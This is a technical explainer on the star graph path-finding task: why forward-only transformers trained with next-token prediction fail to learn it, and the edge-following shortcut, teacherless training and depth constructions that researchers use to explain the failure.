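# Why forward-only transformers fail on the star graph, and whether the cause is representation or optimisation

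## The star graph task and how a transformer is trained on it

The star graph task is a small path-finding problem that researchers use to study whether language models can look ahead. A star graph has several arms extending from one central node. The solver receives the whole graph and the name of the last node on one arm, and must write out that arm from the centre to the end. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the task as a minimal problem in which the solver must work out a later part of the answer before writing an earlier one.

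People find the task easy, but transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, do no better than guessing when they learn it in the usual way, by predicting each next piece of text from what precedes it. Researchers disagree about what this failure means. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects harder tasks that need planning, such as writing a story whose conflict depends on a backstory told only later. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, doubts that it extends much beyond tasks where a model must reconstruct a graph from shuffled edges. A more basic question is whether transformers are unable to compute the answer or can compute it but can't learn how.

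### The task

An example star graph has nine nodes, numbered 1 to 9, with node 7 at the centre. One arm runs 7, 3, 9, 1, 4 and the other runs 7, 8, 2, 6, 5. The goal is node 4, so the correct answer is 7 3 9 1 4. The numbers are only names, and each problem gets a new random set of them, so nothing about node 3 in one graph carries over to the next.

A language model receives this graph as a sequence of tokens, the units into which a model's input is cut; here each node number is one token. The eight edges come in random order, each as a pair with the node nearer the start in front:

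2 6, 1 4, 7 8, 3 9, 6 5, 7 3, 9 1, 8 2

The start and goal, 7 4, follow the edges, and the answer comes last. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's format, a vertical bar separates the edges, a slash precedes the start and goal, and an equals sign precedes the answer. The edges must be shuffled because if each arm's edges were listed together in order, the node after the start would always be a fixed distance before the goal, and a solver could find it by counting positions, without following any edges.

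A solver working forward from the start, node 7, must first choose between the edges to 3 and 8. Nothing near the start distinguishes them, because the arms are equally long and both neighbours have one edge coming in and one going out. This report calls the node right after the start the first step. A solver that picks it at random from the d neighbours is right with probability 1/d. There are no more forks after the first step, so 1/d is also the probability of getting the whole path right. That is one half for this graph and one fifth for a graph with five arms.

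Tracing the path backwards from node 4 involves no choices, because every node except the start has exactly one incoming edge. Node 4 stands second only in the pair 1 4, so the node before it is 1. Node 1 stands second only in 9 1, node 9 only in 3 9, and node 3 only in 7 3. Reversing this chain gives the answer. However, a model that writes from left to right has to complete three of these lookups, from 4 to 1 to 9 to 3, before it can write its first step. It could instead follow both arms outwards from the start and check which one ends at 4, but it would also have to do this before writing the first step.

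### Counting the size of a graph

From here on, G(d, l) means a star graph with d arms, each of l nodes including the start. It has d(l − 1) + 1 nodes and d(l − 1) edges, so the running example, with nine nodes and eight edges, is G(2, 5). Bachmann and Nagarajan use this notation in their experiments, although an earlier passage of their paper gives the length in edges. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, follow them. Frydenlund counts the same way but uses other letters, and Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, give the size in words. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, instead leave the start out of the count.

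| Source | Name for the running example | What the length counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and Nagarajan; Hu and colleagues | G(2, 5) | nodes on an arm, with the start |
| Frydenlund | D = 2, M = 5 | nodes on an arm, with the start |
| Huang and colleagues | 2-path 5-node | nodes on an arm, with the start |
| Xu and colleagues | k = 2, m = 4 | nodes on an arm, without the start |

Because m is one less than l, the two papers can appear to contradict each other. Xu and colleagues report that a small transformer trained from scratch solves graphs with m = 3 and two to five arms, and they contrast this with the complete failure in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments. But m = 3 corresponds to l = 4, and the shortest arm Bachmann and Nagarajan tested was l = 5. Xu and colleagues' network also fails at that length (m = 4), so the results agree where the experiments overlap.

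Two smaller differences also matter when comparing results. Xu and colleagues ask only for the first step, while most other experiments ask for the whole arm. Xu and colleagues also include the last hop to the start when they count m backward steps, which gives four in the running example, though three already reveal the first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan draw node names from a pool of 100, Hu and colleagues use 50, and *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) uses 30. A larger pool leaves the shape of the graph unchanged but greatly increases the number of different problems.

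### How a transformer processes the list

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects both the token and its position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network processes the result at each position separately.

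For attention, the layer computes three new vectors at every position, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at position i with the key at position j, and the better they match, the more of the value at j flows into position i. A University of Washington lecture gives the rule for all positions at once, written here with c for the length of a key vector:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}+M}{\sqrt{c}}\right)V,\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & j\le i\\ -\infty & j>i\end{cases}$$

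The softmax function converts each row of scores into non-negative weights that add up to one. The matrix M is the causal mask, which adds minus infinity to the scores for later positions. This makes their weights zero, so no position receives information from a later one. A network with this mask is a forward-only transformer, also called causal, autoregressive or decoder-only.

In the list above, the pair 1 4 comes second and the pair 9 1 comes seventh. Because of the mask, the vectors at 1 4 cannot include the fact that 9 precedes 1, and only positions from the seventh pair onwards can join the two edges. The start and goal come after the list, so the network processes every edge without information about which node is the goal.

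Each layer outputs a vector at every position, called the hidden state. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer with 12 layers and the pretrained GPT-2 Large, which has 36. After the last layer, an output head converts the hidden state at each position into a probability for each possible next token.

### Training and generation

Write q for the question (the edges, the start and the goal) and r₁, …, r_l for the tokens of the correct answer. Next-token prediction adjusts the network's weights θ to make this loss small, averaged over the training problems:

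$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{l}\log p_\theta\left(r_i\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}\right)$$

The running example contributes five terms to the loss. The first is the negative log-probability of 7 given q, the second is that of 3 given q and 7, the third is that of 9 given q, 7 and 3, and so on to the goal. The question contributes no terms because, as Frydenlund notes, its random nodes can't be predicted. Gradient descent computes which direction to change each weight slightly to lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats with new examples. A network that gives every correct token probability one has a loss of zero. A network that divides its probability evenly between 3 and 8 and gets everything else right has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. With d arms, this loss is log d.

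Every term uses the correct earlier tokens, whatever the network would have predicted. This is called teacher forcing. If the network gives 8 a high probability as the first step when the correct step is 3, training penalises that prediction but still supplies 3 as input for the next one.

During generation, the model isn't given the correct answer, so it appends each token it picks to the input and continues from there. If it writes 8, the next input ends in 7 8, and even if the model follows every edge correctly from there, it reaches node 5.

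Bachmann and Nagarajan insist on separating training from generation because a common criticism of language models concerns only generation. If each token is wrong with a small probability ε, an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability of only about (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.01 and 200 tokens, the chance of at least one error is roughly 87 percent. But this argument assumes that training has produced a good next-token predictor that makes only occasional errors. On the star graph, the error occurs at the first step, before errors can accumulate.

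By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any sequence is a product of next-token probabilities, so every task, including the star graph, has a next-token predictor that fits it perfectly. This familiar defence of next-token prediction is correct, but it doesn't show whether a transformer of a given size can represent that predictor, or whether training would find it.

### Three meanings of "representation", and two other ways to fail

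Papers on the star graph use the word "representation" for three different things.

Hu and colleagues write that transformers can represent solutions to the star graph, "so the problem here is one of optimization". Their claim about representation concerns expressive power, the set of functions that some setting of the weights can compute. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) describes research on expressive power as the study of what transformers can or cannot encode in their weights, and adds that much of it has little connection to learning. Frydenlund likewise cautions that a proof of this kind for the star graph establishes that a suitable transformer exists but leaves open whether training can produce it.

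Yet Frydenlund also concludes that the difficulty is "partially due to representation", where "representation" means how the problem is written. The edges can be shuffled individually or as whole arms, and the question can come before or after the graph. Each version describes the same graph and has the same answer, but under a causal mask they require different computations, because token order determines which facts the model can combine at each position. A model can therefore have a "representation problem" in this sense even if it has ample expressive power.

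A third use concerns what the hidden state encodes after training. Hu and colleagues define a belief state as a vector from which one can sample the rest of the sequence with the correct probabilities. They prove that good next-token prediction does not guarantee one. Their example is a language with two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so a network can give A and B the same hidden state after the first letter and still predict the next letter perfectly. That shared state does not contain enough information to determine the last letter. This does not increase the loss, because the network can look back at the first letter when it predicts the last one. So a hidden state may lack information about the future even in a network that has reached the lowest possible loss.

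An optimisation failure differs from all of these because suitable weights exist but gradient descent does not reach them. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) gives a clear example, an artificial language in which each sequence is a single random symbol repeated. Transformers can provably model this language with any number of symbols. Even so, it became harder for a network with 106 million parameters (excluding embeddings) to learn as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) finds a similar gap between what transformers can represent and what they learn for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones.

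A network overfits when it fits its training problems through accidental features that new problems do not share. This can easily happen with star graphs. With 100 names to draw from, G(2, 5) allows on the order of 10¹⁸ combinations of graph and goal, so practically no graph appears twice with different goals. Frydenlund points out that a network can then find many chance correlations between nodes in the graph and the correct first step. To rule out this explanation, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, generated new graphs throughout training and used only as many names as the graph had nodes. Forward-only transformers still did not learn the task, even with nine nodes, the size of the running example. A shortage of samples may therefore worsen the failure, but it cannot fully explain it.

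Learning theory has a standard way to separate these causes. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) divides a network's error into three parts. Approximation error comes from the limits of what the network can express. Statistical error comes from measuring the loss on a finite sample. Optimisation error is the gap between the training loss the algorithm reached and the lowest possible training loss.

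Applied strictly, the scheme classifies the same failure differently depending on the training data. On a fixed training set, a large network can memorise the first step of every problem. Its training loss then approaches zero while its accuracy on new graphs stays at 1/d, as happened on G(5, 5) in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026). This is formally statistical error. With an endless supply of new graphs, memorising does not help and the loss stays near log d. This is optimisation error if weights that solve the task exist. In both cases gradient descent has failed to find the same short procedure, reading backwards from the goal, and most writers on the star graph mean this failure when they speak of an optimisation problem.

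The cause depends on whether any setting of the weights lets a forward-only transformer of ordinary depth compute the first step from the question alone. If none does, the cause is expressive power, and no change to the training will help. If one does, the remaining questions are why gradient descent on the next-token loss does not find it, and whether training would find it with a different written form or with an objective that makes the hidden state carry more of the path.

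## The failure and the shortcut behind it

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on the star graph. They trained GPT-Mini, the small 12-layer transformer, from scratch. GPT-2 Large was pretrained on ordinary text before they trained it on graphs. The third network, Mamba, reads tokens one at a time and updates an internal state of fixed size instead of using attention. They included Mamba, which is not a transformer, to see whether the failure depends on the transformer's design.

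Each size of graph had its own set of 200,000 training problems. The test graphs were new but the same size, so they never had more or longer arms than the training graphs. GPT-2 Large usually answered every training problem correctly after about 10 epochs, or passes through the training set. The networks trained from scratch ran for up to 500 epochs, because a network sometimes begins to solve new problems long after it has fitted its training set, an effect called grokking.

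None of the models grokked the task. On new graphs with two arms of five nodes, GPT-Mini wrote the correct arm 49.8 percent of the time, GPT-2 Large 48.9 percent and Mamba 48.5 percent. With two arms of 20 nodes, accuracy was almost the same, between 48.7 and 49.2 percent. It was between 19.1 and 20.2 percent with five arms, and between 8.1 and 10.3 percent with ten. All are close to 1/d. Since the same models answered the training problems perfectly, they must have memorised the first step for each training graph without learning how to find it.

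Mamba also fails on the star graph, so attention is unlikely to be the cause. But Mamba reads from left to right too, so the comparison doesn't show whether reading direction matters.

Other researchers have reproduced the result under different conditions. Frydenlund trained a smaller transformer on two million problems, with 11 runs for each number of arms from two to five, and none of the 44 runs succeeded. Huang and colleagues varied the amount of training data for the two-arm, five-node graph, and accuracy stayed at 50 percent. Hu and colleagues also found accuracy of at most 1/d, even though they generated new graphs for every training batch. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes the original fixed set of 200,000 graphs as the more challenging setup.

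### Errors in generation and errors in training

Nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from one token, the first step, rather than from small errors that accumulate over a long answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this by giving GPT-Mini the correct first step and letting it write the rest of the arm. Its accuracy barely fell, even when the arms had 40 nodes. The chance of a fully correct answer did shrink exponentially with length, as the usual argument predicts, but it stayed very high because errors at individual nodes were so rare.

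Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the two kinds of failure need different remedies. If a network predicts each next token well, with only occasional errors, a program built around it can check the output, back up and try again. If training never produced a good predictor, they say, nothing added afterwards can recover the plan.

This second claim is too strong for the star graph. A program could make the network write out an arm, check whether the last node is the goal, and try another neighbour of the start if it isn't. It would find the correct arm in at most d attempts. However, the program would be doing the search while the network only followed edges, so the diagnosis of the network still holds.

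### How the edge-following shortcut works

Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation begins with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier nodes at every step of training. In the running example, the edges are 2 6, 1 4, 7 8, 3 9, 6 5, 7 3, 9 1 and 8 2, the start is 7 and the goal is 4. The network has to make five predictions:

| Answer tokens already given | Token to predict | What is enough to predict it |
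|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | copying the start from the question |
| 7 | 3 | tracing the path back from the goal, since both 7 8 and 7 3 leave node 7 |
| 7 3 | 9 | finding the edge 3 9 |
| 7 3 9 | 1 | finding the edge 9 1 |
| 7 3 9 1 | 4 | finding the edge 1 4, or copying the goal from the question |

Every node between the start and the goal has exactly one edge leading away from the start. So to predict each node after the first step, the network only has to find the edge that begins with the node it has just received and output the node at the other end. This edge-following shortcut doesn't use the goal or look ahead.

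Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that tapped out answers to arithmetic problems by responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The horse got the answers wrong when the trainer was absent. In the star graph, the correct earlier nodes are the equivalent of the trainer's cues.

The rule is correct, though, so the word "cheat" can mislead. A perfect solver could also use it after choosing the right first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish it from the shortcuts researchers usually find in language models, which connect superficial features of a question with its answer and fail when the test questions differ from the training questions. The edge-following shortcut instead connects one part of the answer with the next. It arises only because training reveals the earlier part, and the resulting network fails even on the kind of questions it trained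 on. More data would not remove the shortcut, since the rule fits every possible star graph.

Transformers learn this kind of lookup easily. It resembles an induction head, a common attention pattern that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues add that networks tend to learn simple predictive features first, which weakens the training signal for more complex ones.

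The signal weakens as the network learns to follow edges. Each token has a score, which the softmax turns into a probability. If the network gives the correct token probability p, the derivative of that token's loss term with respect to its score is p − 1. Once the network follows edges reliably, p is close to 1 for every node after the first step, and for the start node, which is equally easy to copy. The derivatives for these nodes are therefore close to zero. In the running example, only the term for node 3 still has a substantial effect on the weights. For an arm of 20 nodes, that is one term out of 20.

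The other loss terms could have helped the network learn the backward solution. If it had to predict node 1 from the question alone, it would need to find the node before the goal, which is the first backward lookup. Predicting node 9 would take a second lookup, and predicting node 3 a third. Teacher forcing removes the need for these backward lookups, because a single forward lookup predicts 9 and 1 just as well. The network then has to learn the entire backward chain from predicting the first step, node 3, alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this token "indecipherable" and argue that learning it requires a search that grows exponentially with arm length.

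### Testing the explanation

If this account is right, the trained networks should follow whichever arm they are started on. They should also do better when the answer is changed so that the shortcut either solves the task or stops working. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested both predictions, and also trained a network to output only the first step. The table gives their results as percentages, in the order GPT-Mini / GPT-2 Large / Mamba.

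| Test | 2 arms of 5 nodes | 2 arms of 20 nodes | 5 arms of 5 nodes | 10 arms of 5 nodes | 20 arms of 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an arm at random | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Standard training | 49.8 / 48.9 / 48.5 | 49.1 / 49.2 / 48.7 | 19.1 / 19.4 / 20.2 | 8.1 / 10.3 / 9.3 | 0.0 / 3.5 / 0.0 |
| Following an arm picked at random | 99.7 / 99.8 / 97.6 | 100 / 99.7 / 98.3 | 100 / 100 / 99.5 | 99.8 / 99.8 / 95.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
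| Training on reversed answers | 99.7 / 99.9 / 98.5 | 99.8 / 99.9 / 96.2 | 100 / 99.6 / 99.1 | 99.8 / 99.8 / 99.5 | 0.0 / 99.9 / 0.0 |
| Training with the answer hidden | 99.9 / 99.9 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 99.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 97.8 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Training on the first step only (GPT-2 Large) | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a trained network the start and a randomly chosen neighbour, then let it continue. Given 7 8 in the running example, a network that follows edges would write 2 6 5, although the goal is 4. On graphs with up to ten arms, the networks followed the given arm to its end between 95.9 and 100 percent of the time. With ten arms, nine out of ten randomly chosen neighbours are wrong, so the networks must have been following wrong arms as readily as correct ones. First-step accuracy, measured separately on graphs with d = 2, 3,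 5 and 10 arms, was about 1/d.

Frydenlund tracked the order in which a transformer learned the answer tokens and found that it learned the goal second, after the start and before the nodes in between. This is probably because the goal always appears in the same place in the question and in the answer, so the network can copy it. Ordinary training accuracy can't distinguish copying the goal from following the last edge, because both give the same result on every correct arm. The test on wrong arms can distinguish them, because copying would produce 4 and following the edge would produce 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks completed wrong arms almost perfectly, so they must have been following the last edge by the end of training.

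The graphs with 20 arms are an exception. They have 81 nodes and 80 edges, and all three networks struggled to fit even the training data. The figures for GPT-2 Large are also hard to reconcile, because it wrote the correct arm 3.5 percent of the time but scored zero when it had to follow a given arm. GPT-Mini and Mamba failed on these graphs even with reversed answers, which require no looking ahead, so their results here are weak evidence about planning.

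**Reversed answers.** Bachmann and Nagarajan next trained the networks to write the arm from the goal to the start, which is 4 1 9 3 7 in the running example. In this direction, no prediction involves a choice. All three networks learned the task almost perfectly on graphs with up to ten arms, and GPT-2 Large also learned it with 20 arms. All of Frydenlund's runs with reversed answers also succeeded.

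Training on reversed answers still uses teacher forcing and single-edge lookups, but the lookups now solve the task, so neither is harmful in itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that the backward solution is "not only expressible by our architectures, but also learnable". The experiment does not establish this, because the network outputs each node of a reversed answer before finding the next, so no prediction takes more than one lookup. In the original task, with a five-node arm, it must complete three lookups before it outputs the first step.

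**Hidden answers.** Teacherless training is a closer test, because it keeps the original order of the answer. It replaces the earlier answer tokens in the input with copies of a dummy token, written x here, while the targets stay the same:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacherless}}(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{l}\log p_\theta\big(r_i\mid q,\underbrace{x,\dots,x}_{i-1}\big)$$

The network now has to predict every node from the question alone, in both training and testing. It can't follow edges from the previous node because it never receives that node. Other researchers had proposed the method to generate text faster, and Bachmann and Nagarajan adopted it to disable the shortcut.

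GPT-2 Large solved graphs with two, five and ten arms of five nodes, and one with two arms of ten nodes (98.8 percent), but failed with arms of 20 nodes. GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graph, and Mamba solved none. In most failed cases, the networks could not even fit the training data. They scored zero rather than 1/d because guessing the first step correctly no longer helps a network write the rest.

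Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in transformers they trained from scratch. Teacherless training worked on G(2, 5) but failed on G(5, 5) and G(2, 20). GPT-2 Large's success with more arms could come from its size or from its pretraining on text, and these experiments don't separate the two.

The order of learning supports the explanation in the cases where teacherless training worked. On G(5, 5), GPT-2 Large became accurate on the later nodes first and on the first step last. Finding the node before the goal takes one lookup, finding the node before that takes two, and the network appears to have built the chain in this order. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed the same sequence when they repeated the experiment. In later work, Frydenlund argues that hiding the answer helps mainly because predicting each later node becomes a smaller version of the problem the network must solve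 for the first step.

These successes also show that transformers can represent the solution for some star graphs. The causal mask prevents a network from using later positions to work out the first step, so a teacherless network that gets this step right must have computed it from the question and at most the start of the dummy sequence. There are therefore weights with which GPT-2 Large can solve G(5, 5) and G(10, 5) in a single pass, and weights with which GPT-Mini can solve G(2, 5). Standard training fails on these graphs because it doesn't find such weights. No teacherless network solved graphs with arms of 20 nodes, so these results don't show whether transformers can represent the solution there.

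Bachmann and Nagarajan saw a milder effect in three-digit addition. The leading digits of a sum depend on carries from the digits to their right, so writing the sum from left to right also requires some looking ahead. GPT-Mini learned addition from fewer examples with teacherless training than with standard training, and from slightly fewer still when the digits of the sum were reversed. Standard training was only slower on this task, whereas it failed on the star graph. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that a shortcut is involved here too, perhaps because each leading digit gives some information about the next, but they could not identify it precisely.

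### Does the shortcut make the first step hard?

Teacherless training both disables the shortcut and uses the later nodes to train the backward solution, so its success does not show how the shortcut causes the failure.

The first step may be easy to learn on its own, with the shortcut interfering, for instance by leading gradient descent to weights from which it can't improve. Or the first step may be hard in any case, and the shortcut only removes the signal that would have made it easier. Training a network to output only the first step distinguishes between these explanations, because there are no later nodes for it to predict using the shortcut.

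Bachmann and Nagarajan ran this experiment with GPT-2 Large, keeping the same training setup and number of examples. Accuracy remained at chance for every graph size, as the last row of the table shows. Frydenlund obtained the same result with two to five arms, where all 11 runs for each number of arms overfitted and failed. Noroozizadeh and colleagues later confirmed that a transformer fails to learn the first step in isolation.

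Xu and colleagues, who also trained only on the first step, report that a small transformer first learns to name any neighbour of the start, which brings its accuracy to 1/d. It then either learns the full procedure or memorises the training graphs, and with five-node arms it memorises them. So a network can get stuck at 1/d without ever having learned to follow edges along an arm.

These results rule out the first possibility as an explanation of the failure. The shortcut removes helpful signal, but the first step is hard to learn even without the shortcut.

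Bachmann and Nagarajan's wording allowed the other reading. They wrote that once a network has perfected the shortcut, "it is significantly harder for the model to learn the correct solution now". One of them explained in correspondence with Frydenlund, who had worked from an earlier version of their paper, that they meant harder than at an imagined earlier point in training, when the network has not yet learned the shortcut and could still learn from the whole answer. In the published paper, they also argue that the shortcut reduces the task to learning the first step in isolation, which is hard.

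Hu and colleagues write that after a network learns the shortcut, finding the correct solution becomes "exceedingly difficult". Learning the solution from the signal that remains is that difficult, but it is just as difficult for a network that never learned the shortcut.

Even this narrower claim doesn't cover every case. On G(2, 20), teacherless training restored a signal from every node on the arm, but all three networks still failed, which suggests that lost signal isn't the whole problem. Disabling the shortcut isn't always necessary either. Frydenlund found changes to the training data that let ordinary next-token training succeed while the shortcut remains available. On the other hand, Huang and colleagues found that next-token training begins to work on binary trees, where the path forks at every step and following a single edge is no longer enough.

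The first step is harder to learn on its own when the arm is longer. With three-node arms, it is the node before the goal, and Bachmann and Nagarajan expect a network to learn this easily. With four-node arms, finding it takes two lookups, and these were the longest arms that Xu and colleagues' small transformer could learn. The much larger pretrained models they fine-tuned on the same task got no further than five or six nodes.

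## What a transformer of a given depth can represent

Longer arms may be harder because a network runs out of layers before it can finish the backward lookups. Teacherless training succeeds with GPT-2 Large on two arms of five or ten nodes, which rules out this explanation for those graphs but not for arms of 20 nodes. Ruling it out for 20-node arms requires constructing suitable weights by hand.

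### Stepping back one edge per layer

The running example lists the edges 2 6, 1 4, 7 8, 3 9, 6 5, 7 3, 9 1 and 8 2, followed by the start and goal, 7 4. The network has to predict node 3 when the answer so far contains only the start, node 7. This position comes after the whole question, so the causal mask doesn't block attention to any edge.

The simplest construction uses layer 1 for preparation. At the second token of every pair, an attention head copies in the previous token, so that this position holds both ends of its edge. At the answer position, another head copies the goal, node 4, from its fixed place in the question. In layer 2, the answer position uses 4 as its query, which matches the pair whose second node is 4, and it receives that pair's first node, 1. Layer 3 does the same with 1 and returns 9. Layer 4 does the same with 9 and returns 3, the first step.

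An arm of l nodes takes l − 2 lookups, so this method needs l − 1 layers, which is four for a five-node arm and 19 for a 20-node arm. The number of arms doesn't affect the number of layers, because the backward route never forks. Other heads can follow edges forwards for the later answer tokens.

Softmax attention never puts all its weight on one position, so each lookup mixes in a little of what is stored at other positions. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) shows how a layer can correct this. The paper represents each node by a vector with a 1 in its own entry and zeros elsewhere. Suppose attention puts at least 1 − δ of its weight on the right position, for some small δ. The layer doubles the result, subtracts one from every entry and sets negative entries to zero. This leaves a number between 1 − 2δ and 1 in the right entry and exact zeros in all the others,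 so errors don't build up from one lookup to the next.

### Doubling the reach with each layer

Stepping back leaves most of the network unused, because after layer 1 only the answer position computes anything useful. The same layers can also combine the pairs with one another. After layer 1, the position of the pair 9 1 stores that 9 is one step before 1. In layer 2, that position looks up the pair that ends in 9, which is 3 9, and records that 3 is two steps before 1. Joining two such records in layer 3 gives a reach of four steps, and the reach doubles again with each further layer.

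Meanwhile, the answer position uses whichever records add up to the distance it has to cover. In the running example that is three steps, or one plus two:

| Layer | Stepping back: node at the answer position | Doubling: node at the answer position | Doubling: record at the pair 9 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 is one step before 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 is two steps before 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | |
| 4 | 3 | | |

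A 20-node arm takes 18 steps. The answer position moves two steps in layer 3, stays there while the records grow, and moves the other 16 in layer 6. In general, doubling needs ⌊log₂(l − 2)⌋ + 2 layers for an arm of l nodes, where the brackets mean rounding down, so a five-node arm needs three layers and a 20-node arm needs six.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that a forward-only transformer can follow k links, or hops, in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, with one head per layer and vectors of constant length. Their task uses a string of letters, such as b a e b c a b e b d e a. The first hop goes from the final a back to the previous a, then to the letter after it, b. The second hop does the same from that b and reaches c. The answer is the letter reached after k hops. When they trained transformers on this task, four layers were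 enough for four hops, five for eight and six for 16, which is about the depth the theorem predicts.

### What the causal mask costs

In the letter task, every hop leads to an earlier position, so the mask never blocks one, but it can block hops in a star graph's shuffled list. The position of 9 1 can look up 3 9 only because 9 1 comes seventh and 3 9 comes fourth. If the two pairs swapped places, the mask would block the lookup and the three-layer solution would fail. On a 20-node arm, 18 pairs lie on the route from the goal back to the first step. The chance that a random order places each of them after the pair it has to look up is one in 18!, or about one in 6 × 10¹⁵.

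The later pair can still make the join. If 3 9 came after 9 1, its position could look up the pair that begins with 9 and record the same fact. But a pair late in the list may then be the only place where many overlapping stretches of the arm can be joined. If the number of heads and the length of the vectors grow with the arm, the network can store all of these records and the number of layers stays logarithmic. A narrow network may instead have to step back from the answer position, which the mask does not affect.

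A theorem by Chen and colleagues suggests that this limitation is real. As Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One*, a forward-only transformer with L layers can apply L functions in sequence only if the length of its vectors grows as a power of the input length. Tracing an arm backwards also applies a sequence of functions, one for each level of the graph, but the theorem does not directly cover functions of this special kind.

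Frydenlund wrote a solution for masked networks in RASP, a small programming language whose operations imitate the parts of a transformer. Element-wise operations correspond to the feed-forward network. Attention corresponds to a "select" operation, which marks which tokens match, and an "aggregate" operation, which moves information between them. A valid program proves that a transformer with suitable weights exists, and the program's length gives an upper limit on the number of layers needed. RASP has no loops, but for a fixed arm length the programmer can write out every repetition.

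Three of Frydenlund's programs for shuffled edges ignore the mask and move along the arms one edge at a time. A fourth uses doubling and stores its intermediate results at the tokens that separate the edges. The program for masked networks starts from the pairs that leave the start, 7 8 and 7 3, labels each with its own first step, and extends both arms outwards. It needs two rules:

- If the next edge comes earlier in the list, the current position copies the next node from it.
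- If the next edge comes later, the later position copies the label and carries on from there.

In the running example, the pair 7 3 begins with the label 3. The next edge, 3 9, comes earlier, so the position of 7 3 copies node 9. The edge after that, 9 1, comes later, so its position copies the label 3. The last edge, 1 4, comes earlier again, so the position of 9 1 copies node 4. That position now holds both the goal and the correct first step, and one more lookup can retrieve the answer.

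This program requires the question to come before the graph. Otherwise, a masked position could identify the start only by counting the edges that leave it, and it may not be able to see all of them yet. Bachmann and Nagarajan put the question last, so the proof doesn't cover their format, but stepping back from the answer position does.

Frydenlund suggests that the need for two rules may explain why forward-only networks find the task harder to learn. This can't be the whole explanation, because when the question comes last, stepping back uses one rule throughout and networks still fail to learn it.

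### Depth on graphs with forks and cycles

An arbitrary directed graph can have forks, dead ends and cycles, unlike a star graph traced backwards. Ma and Sojoudi use the proof-checking language Lean to prove three results about depth on such graphs. They measure a layer's size by how much information its attention can deliver to a single position, rather than by its number of weights. This amount is the number of heads times the length of the vectors times the number of bits per entry.

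Their first theorem is that a one-layer network needs size of order N² on dense graphs with N nodes and on the order of N² edges. Even finding where a node's only outgoing edge leads requires this size. In the proof, two people, Alice and Bob, build the input together. Alice has M secret bits and encodes each one in the end node of a different edge. Bob picks one edge and makes it the only edge that leaves the query node. If the network finds the end of that edge, Bob learns Alice's bit.

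To run a one-layer network, Bob only needs Alice to send him the total that her tokens contribute to each attention head at the last position. The length of that message is about the layer's size. Alice doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so by a standard theorem her message must have on the order of M bits. The layer's size must therefore also be of order M, which is N² on a dense graph. A star graph has one fewer edge than it has nodes, so the quadratic requirement doesn't arise there.

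In a two-layer transformer, the first layer can join the two ends of each edge, just as in stepping back, before the second looks anything up. Ma and Sojoudi show that two layers of size O(N log N) can then carry out depth-first search, provided the network writes down every move. Depth-first search goes to an unvisited neighbour whenever there is one and otherwise returns to the node it came from. One attention head scores the unvisited neighbours, and another gives a lower score to the node to return to, so the network turns back only at a dead end. They also prove that training can find this solution under a suitable curriculum.

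On the running example, such a network might write 8 2 6 5, return through 6 2 8 7, and then write 3 9 1 4. It reaches the goal after 12 moves but fails the star graph task, which requires choosing the correct arm on the first attempt.

For that, the network has to look ahead before it writes. Ma and Sojoudi's third construction has k layers, with k at least 3, and moves to a neighbour that leads to the goal whenever the goal is within 1 + 2^(k−3) edges of the current node. Each edge's position stores the set of nodes within reach of each of its ends. The first two layers fill in the nearest nodes, each middle layer doubles the reach, and the last layer checks which neighbour's set contains the goal. On a star graph, the goal is l − 1 edges from the start, so the horizon gives the longest arm on which this network is certain to find the first step:

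| Layers k | Horizon in edges | Longest star-graph arm, in nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 7 | 17 | 18 |
| 8 | 33 | 34 |

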